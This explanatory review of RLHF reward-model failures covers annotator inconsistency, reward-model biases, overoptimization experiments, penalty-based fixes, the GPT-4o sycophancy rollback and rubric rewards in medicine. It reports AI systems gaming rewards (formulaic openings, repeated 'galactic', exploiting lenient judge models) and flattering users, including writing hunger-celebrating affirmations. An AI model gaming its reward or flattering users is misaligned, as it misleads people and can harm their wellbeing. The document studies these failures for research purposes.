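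In one dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Some prompts were the same request in different words. When one person rated two such versions, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

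Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The 18.6 percent seems to add together two separate results from simulated panels of five annotators. Using only consistent annotators changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 percent, and using only inconsistent ones changed it for 11 prompts.

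Their measure of consistency is also disputable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on one topic can differ greatly in harm, so the measure may count an annotator who judges each one carefully as inconsistent.

Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The direction of this effect matters more than its exact size, because hiring more annotators would average out random errors but not a shared lean toward "harmless". The researchers did not train a reward model, so it is still unknown how much this would affect one. They also studied ratings of single items, which were mostly borderline in the harm dataset, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two responses is clearly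 better.

A second problem can arise even when each annotator always gives the same answer to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators mean "informative" and always choose response A, while 40 mean "supportive" and always choose response B. The best-fitting reward model scores A about 0.41 higher than B. The gap would be the same if all 100 agreed on what "helpful" means and found A only slightly better.

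Li and colleagues view disagreement more favorably. In their data, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. AI safety models also predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual. These patterns suggest that some disagreement reflects real differences in values. However, personal traits alone explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while the content of the prompts explained 27 percent.

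The two explanations call for different remedies. If people value different things, a company might adapt the chatbot to each user. If they read the question differently, it should define "helpful" before asking. The choices alone don't show which remedy is right, so the company has to ask annotators what they mean by "helpful", much as a psychologist interviews people about a job before writing a test for it.

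### Biases in the fitted model

A reward model can make mistakes even when its labels are good, because it has to infer which features of a response led people to choose it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that could mislead it: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed about the same. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

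Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50 percent. The models favored the version with more structure 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. People also liked lists, so the strong preference for structure was not always an error. The models agreed with people about structure more often than about any other feature.

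The training data help to explain the errors. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with list formatting 65.5 percent of the time when only one had that. These are mild tendencies, and jargon may be more common in answers that are better for other reasons. The fitted models exaggerated these tendencies. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

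The results for flattery were less expected. The reward models favored the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, or slightly less. Language models acting as judges favored it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Replacing human annotators with a judge model could therefore add a bias the annotators did not have.

### What optimization does to the score

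A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor target, because its accuracy holds only for responses like those in its data. As training raises the scores, the language model starts to write responses that were rare in the data or absent from it. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats this as the method's central difficulty. No human choice constrains the scores of these new responses, and training favors the ones the reward model overrates.

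In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which small reward models imitated a large one, the decline was as regular under reinforcement learning as under best-of-n selection. The gain in the large model's score followed d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are again fitted constants. The gain peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at ln d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

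With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models predicted choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, and it did not improve the true score at any given amount of drift.

This experiment favored reward models by treating the large model's choices as the truth. Every label was therefore correct by definition, and the whole decline came from the small models' errors in imitating the large one. Any bias in human annotators' choices would add to those errors, and this kind of experiment cannot detect it. Random errors in the choices seem to do less harm. When Aouad and colleagues added some in a similar experiment, the gain still grew with the amount of data in the same way.

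### Two hundred steps of counseling and fiction

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested preference reward models on the language model Qwen3.5, with human preferences as the labels. They chose two tasks whose answers no program can check.

In the first task, the model acted as a counselor and wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. A separate benchmark, MindEval, measured actual quality. In MindEval, the model talks to simulated patients, and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five aspects of counseling. In the second task, the model wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. A separate creative writing benchmark, also scored by a judge model, measured actual quality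 from 0 to 100.

Each run lasted 200 training steps, with 512 responses per step. In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. The counseling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at step 200, and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8.

In one run, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end of the other, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some patterns also spread to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, even though the reward model did not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts for stories that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 percent to 59 percent.

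A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to reject one for opening with "Okay". The opening is a fault only when many replies use it, which a comparison of two single replies can't show. A target built from such comparisons therefore leaves out variety, and better annotators could not correct this.

The researchers also tried longer conversations, letting the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient in each one. The reward model scored every reply after seeing the conversation so far, so it could in principle penalize a counselor for repeating "Okay". The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

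### Retraining the reward model

The obvious repair is to train the reward model on examples of its mistakes. Baldo and colleagues had a list of 20 faults from another counseling run and replies that showed them. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply scored high and had none of the listed faults, while the rejected reply had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model.

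The repair did not prevent reward hacking. When they trained the counselor against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward climbed, and most of the faults were new. They tried this only once, for counseling, and the new pairs came from an automatic rule rather than new human choices. Wang and colleagues describe research in which repeated retraining on updated human feedback slowed the decline, although each round helped less than the last.

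Bharadwaj and colleagues had a similar partial success with training pairs that taught reward models to reject jargon, vagueness and the other features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the models had favored these two features no more strongly than people did and the training overcorrected.

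One explanation for these failures is that removing one flaw leaves the optimization pressure in place. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a preference reward model and subtracted points for length. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. In runs without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers conclude that the pressure had moved from length to confidence. Part of the effect may simply be that short answers have less room for doubts and qualifications.

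Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a repair removed a bias or only moved it. To find out, developers have to optimize against the repaired reward model and then examine several features of the resulting responses. Some of the 30 published repairs in their survey may have worked, but none was reported with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had only moved. For example, Baldo and colleagues' original reward model predicted 78.48 percent of choices correctly on a fixed test set and their retrained one 78.61 percent, but developers could not have predicted from either figure what training would do.

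### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy leaves the reward model alone and adds written penalties as faults appear. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent responses with their scores. Its instructions are to find faults that the reward model seems to be rewarding and to describe each one precisely enough for someone to recognize it in a single response. Each round can add at most one penalty. A smaller judge model then checks every new response against the current list, and the training reward becomes:

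reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Suppose one reply scores 2.0 but triggers three penalties totaling 1.5, and a plainer reply scores 1.2 and triggers none. The first ends up with 0.5 and the second with 1.2, so training now favors the plainer reply. A penalty comes off the list once no sampled response triggers it.

The counseling run produced 20 penalties and the writing run 15. One of the counseling penalties, added at step 47, covers filler openings such as "Okay, so". Before that step, these openings spread just as they did in the run without penalties.

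| Task and reward | Benchmark, best | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Both runs reached a higher peak and declined less afterward when penalties were added. Their reward model scores were also lower, as expected if part of the score without penalties came from faults.

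MindEval rates five aspects of counseling, and about half of the gain comes from the one that covers natural wording and the absence of formulaic phrases. Late in training, the version with penalties led by 1.14 points on that aspect and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four. The penalties target formulaic writing directly, so they improved the style of the replies more than the quality of the counseling. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the conversations. The advantage was at least as large under two other judge models, but the results include no psychologists' ratings of the finished counselors.

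This remedy mixes the two kinds of target. The preference model is outcome-learned and still provides the main measure of quality. The penalties are written requirements that developers can read, dispute and delete. But they are only partly theory-first, because nobody derived them from a definition of good counseling. A language model wrote them after reading transcripts, guided by whatever it had already learned about good replies.

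As a result, some of the penalties are debatable. Five of the 20 penalize explaining why a symptom matters or why an exercise works, which patients may sometimes want. They also overlap, despite a step meant to remove duplicates, so a reply could be penalized several times for one explanation. A psychologist with a written definition of the job could decide which explanations belong in a session.

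The method is better suited to contamination than to deficiency because it looks for things that high-scoring responses do but shouldn't. If the reward model gives no weight to some part of good counseling, the method will catch the omission only if the language model that writes the penalties identifies it as a fault. The method also cannot catch a fault before it appears in the responses. But it keeps examining the responses that training currently produces, and Lamparth and colleagues say developers must look there to see whether a bias has moved.

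### Qualities that nobody has written down

Despite these problems, Baldo and colleagues argue against replacing preference models with written rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and people often recognize quality that they cannot define. Most readers could say which of two stories is funnier, but few could write rules for a judge model to rank a thousand stories by humor. The researchers also cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI responses with a shared rubric, so expertise does not necessarily solve the problem.

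Their counseling reward model partly supports this view. It predicted about 78 percent of the choices in its test set, where guessing would give 50 percent, and nobody had to define good counseling to build it. It learned something about what psychologists value, even if some of what it learned was superficial. The better results with penalties also depended on a preference model, since the penalties describe only what to avoid. But no experiment used penalties alone, so the results don't show how much each part contributed. Written rubrics have their own form of reward hacking, and direct comparisons of the two methods have been mixed.

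Lambert makes a similar argument, noting that researchers developed RLHF for goals that are hard to specify. He credits it with much of the warmth and readability that people now expect from chatbots. He also regards overoptimization as unavoidable, because the reward model's score is only a learned stand-in for what people want.

Unwritten biases enter the score in the same way as unwritten qualities, which weakens this case. A single number does not show how much of it reflects tact and how much reflects a familiar opening. To separate them, someone has to read the responses and name one or the other, and faults are usually easier to name. For example, a reader can see that hundreds of stories should not all contain "galactic" without being able to say what makes a story good.

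The score also can't be used to decide when to stop training, since it rose throughout the runs in which quality fell. Baldo and colleagues noticed the fall because they had benchmarks with written standards, so even their test of a preference model relied on someone's definition of quality. For small changes in the counseling score, the benchmarks might be wrong and the reward model might have tracked something they missed, but it is hard to believe that readers wanted nearly every story to be galactic.

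## The GPT-4o update that rewarded users' approval

Baldo and colleagues trained their counselor as an experiment, and no patient relied on it. In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It updated GPT-4o, the underlying model, using a reward based partly on whether users liked its replies. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which the AI company Anthropic defines as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful.

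### What changed in training

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides praising people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

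OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, described the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included fresher data.

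OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not specify what that signal was, but an invented example shows how adding a new signal can weaken an old one without changing it. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. If thumbs make up 30 percent of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher overall by 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. If they make up 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.

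### Why the checks missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and how much people use the product. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

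The A/B test was unlikely to expose a fault in the new reward because the test and the reward measured much the same thing. An audit of the hospital algorithm that looked only at cost would have the same weakness. The offline tests missed the fault because they covered other qualities and none of them tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had turned this written standard into a required test for new models. The closest check was a round of conversations between the model and in-house experts who knew the Model Spec well. Some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favorable numbers and chose to rely on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

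OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The commitment sets no threshold, so much depends on who makes the decision. But a release test has one advantage over a reward because training doesn't push the model to raise its test score at every step. Developers lose some of that advantage if they keep adjusting a model until it passes.

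### Experiments on flattery and ratings

Approval is an accurate label for benefit only if people give their highest ratings to the replies that serve them best. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behavior. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

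The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the reply's quality | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, second sample | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
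| Real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologize or make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received sycophantic ones. Approval is therefore contaminated as a label for benefit, because it includes the pleasure of being told one is right. It is also deficient, because someone rating a reply on the spot cannot know whether it will later harm a friendship.

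Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Stanford University's summary of the research (2026) suggests that people miss the flattery because it comes in neutral, academic language. For example, when a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model credited the user with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

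The evidence of harm is weaker for the real conflicts than for the imagined ones because nobody had judged who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also had no neutral condition, since readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference could come from criticism rather than flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. Its five studies, with 3,075 people, don't directly replicate the earlier experiments because they measured different outcomes. In one, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say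 it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

The harm looked smaller in this research. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But they found its conversations more helpful throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it.

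OpenAI's first account proposed giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight. The trial casts doubt on that remedy, because three weeks of ratings would have favored the sycophantic chatbot, as ratings of a single conversation would. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among personalities, but most people in the choice study picked the sycophantic one.

A study by Hall and Hart suggests that ordinary chatbots already lean toward agreement. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or an unmodified chatbot. They enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer messages to it. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

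*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found the same pattern in a task with a correct answer, where people had to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An unmodified chatbot hindered them as much as one instructed to offer examples that fitted their current guess, and both left them too confident. People did better with random sequences that followed the true rule, because some of those contradicted their guesses. A chatbot can therefore mislead people through its choice of examples, even without praising them.

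### How much of the fault lay with user feedback

These experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but none of them trained a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI shipped several changes at once, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the old reward favored candor by 0.3 points, and the changes to feedback, memory and data favored flattery by 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04. These add up to 0.33, so the combined reward favors flattery, but removing any one change would make it favor candor again. The same would be true if each change contributed 0.11. The combined failure therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed.

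To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. Neither account reports such a test. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Users' ratings still have some value. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users valued ChatGPT's validation as emotional support in difficult times, while others thought its constant approval made its feedback meaningless. An agreeable reply may give someone who only wants comfort what they need.

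Before showing people any replies, a company can ask them whether a good reply should include comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they wanted when seeking advice. People wanted emotional support and validation much more from those close to them than from AI, but valued information about equally from both. These stated wishes are a better guide to what a good reply is than people's reactions to a pleasant conversation, though people may not foresee what will help them. Developers could still use thumbs-down clicks to find replies that need examining, without using the clicks as a reward.

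### Measuring sycophancy in newer models

A company that wants to block sycophantic models needs a way to measure sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed one much as psychologists develop tests. They drew on dictionary definitions and earlier research to write 30 statements, then had 877 people across three studies use them to rate chatbots in written conversations. The final scale has eight statements covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three.

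Readers formed better impressions of excited chatbots and worse impressions of obsequious ones, so training on approval may favor subtle sycophancy over obvious flattery. Sycophancy scores also rose with ratings of empathy, so developers who reduce one could easily reduce the other.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3 percent considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. They disagreed about which behaviors count, especially when a model softens its tone or leaves out criticism to spare a user's feelings. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers personal advice. OpenAI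 said it designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic, but the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

Scores also depend on what researchers treat as a normal amount of agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 48 percentage points more often than people giving advice, who did so 39 percent of the time. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter to the journal *Science*, Meng agreed that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy but questioned the study's methods. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. Their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

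More recent scores show that the problem persists, at least in smaller models. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy first, and with instructions to be sycophantic, at two levels of strength. The table leaves out the milder level.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user kept challenging the answer |
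|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so a company that chose by satisfaction would reject the instruction that made the model more reliable. But participants did not rate the sycophantic versions above the unmodified one, and the quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed small differences. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so those participants weren't rating the factual errors that the benchmark counted.

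Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test of sycophancy alone could have missed the increase or counted it as an improvement.

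## Rubric rewards in medicine and science

OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not require new models to pass a test for it. Developers can give a written standard more influence over a model by building it into the reward. They prepare a rubric for each prompt, and a judge model checks every response against that rubric during training. Many developers now use this method for questions in medicine and science whose answers no program can check.

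### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each rubric item has a weight w, which is positive for something a good answer contains and negative for a fault. The judge model gives each item a verdict g, which is 1 if the item is true of the response and 0 if it isn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

reward = (sum of w × g over positive items + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative items) / (sum of |w| over all items)

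A response's score is the sum of the weights of the desired items it meets and the faults it avoids. Dividing that sum by the rubric's total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which makes rewards from long and short rubrics comparable.

One medical example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

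The table applies their rubric to two invented answers. The long answer quotes the patient's weight and blood values, works through the formula and recommends giving all 780 mEq. The short answer says only to give about 150 mEq over four hours.

| Rubric item | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
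| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | No | No |
| Fault: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 8/23 = 0.35 | 6/23 = 0.26 |

The long answer scores higher even though it recommends five times the reference dose. The formula adds up the item scores, so a model can offset a dangerous dose with points for showing its work.

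For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with coarser ones: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a fault. The short answer then scores higher, 0.36 to 0.32. The weights therefore determine which answer training favors, and neither set was based on an estimate of how much harm an overdose does.

Developers can also show the judge model the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better in the same experiments, but the score doesn't show how much each item counted.

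### Rubrics written by physicians

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries and released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations with rubrics created by physicians. Each rubric item is worth between −10 and +10 points. One item rewards advising the user to see a health professional, and another penalizes listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

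Two Chinese benchmarks give more detail on how clinicians write such rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among fourteen clinicians. Two defined the scope, seven specialists wrote the items, three checked the evidence behind them and two settled disputes. Each item describes one behavior, and no medical claim counts twice. The wording also has to match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different requirements. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians ran a pilot to decide how long a rubric should be. They settled on 30 items per case because shorter rubrics missed core content and longer ones overemphasized minor details.

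This resembles the job analysis and expert review behind an employment test. But a psychologist would also compare the scores with something outside the test, such as whether patients understood the advice or sought care in time. Physicians' agreement on the items is content evidence, but it can't show that a higher score means better care.

### Rubrics written by language models

Physicians' time is expensive, so language models write most training rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had models write 7 to 20 rubric items for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, usually with a reference answer to work from.

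Model-written rubrics can be as good as physicians' rubrics, judging by HealthBench scores. A small model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 percent on 1,000 held-out conversations. It scored 35.9 percent with model-written rubrics if the rubric-writing model was given a reference answer, and 32.0 percent if it wasn't. These scores aren't conclusive, however, because a judge model assigns them by applying more rubrics of the same kind.

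A rubric written this way restates one answer instead of following from a definition of a good one, so it is explicit but not a theory-first target. The item requiring about 150 mEq is only as sound as the reference answer it came from. Mistakes in the question can also get into the rubric. One science question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently meaning emulsifiers. The model-written rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how "immulcifiers" work, whereas a chemist would more likely have corrected the question.

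Models also seem poor at predicting how answers will go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the rubric items describing faults, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that writing useful fault items takes experience of how answers fail. A psychologist doing a job analysis gets that experience by asking about calls that agents handled badly.

### Judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI distinguished two ways a rubric reward can fail. In *judge error*, the judge model credits an item that the response doesn't meet. In *rubric deficiency*, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits part of what makes an answer good.

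The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with model-written rubrics. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses separately and had no influence on training. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of items and the stronger judge on 92.1 percent.

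Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

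The share of false credit can rise even when the number of judge errors stays the same. Suppose the model gains 12 items through real improvement and 8 through judge error in one period, then 4 through real improvement and 8 through error in a later one. The share of false credit rises from 40 to 67 percent, although there are 8 errors in each period. Whatever the cause, a rising share means that a smaller fraction of the rewarded gains is real.

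The HealthBench scores confirm that training with the weak judge eventually made the model worse. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three types, which the bicarbonate rubric can illustrate:

- *Partial credit for compound items* (36.0 percent). The judge credits the item about showing the steps and then noting the lower dose, although the answer only shows the steps.
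- *Treating something implied as stated* (34.6 percent). An answer recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason, and the judge credits it with explaining why the first dose is partial.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4 percent). An answer discusses bicarbonate doses in general, and the judge credits it with recommending the right one.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same, so better-written items can prevent some of them. For example, splitting a compound item in two leaves the judge less room to give partial credit.

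Judge models also have biases that no rubric mentions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced such biases deliberately by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. It tended to do so sooner when good answers already had the feature more often than bad ones, since ordinary training was then reinforcing the feature anyway. A model trained on HealthBench improved from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias, but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

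Developers could avoid much of this by using a better judge, but training needs a verdict on every response. The stronger judge in one later experiment cost twenty times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper sign that training should stop. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric:

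gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The average is per token (a word or piece of a word). The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to write what the rubric calls for without being given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop. But the gap measures how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't be used to detect deficiencies in the rubric itself.

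### Rubric deficiency

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for deficiency by comparing the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. When the panel of three models graded 500 pairs of answers with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The table gives the panel's average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

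| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

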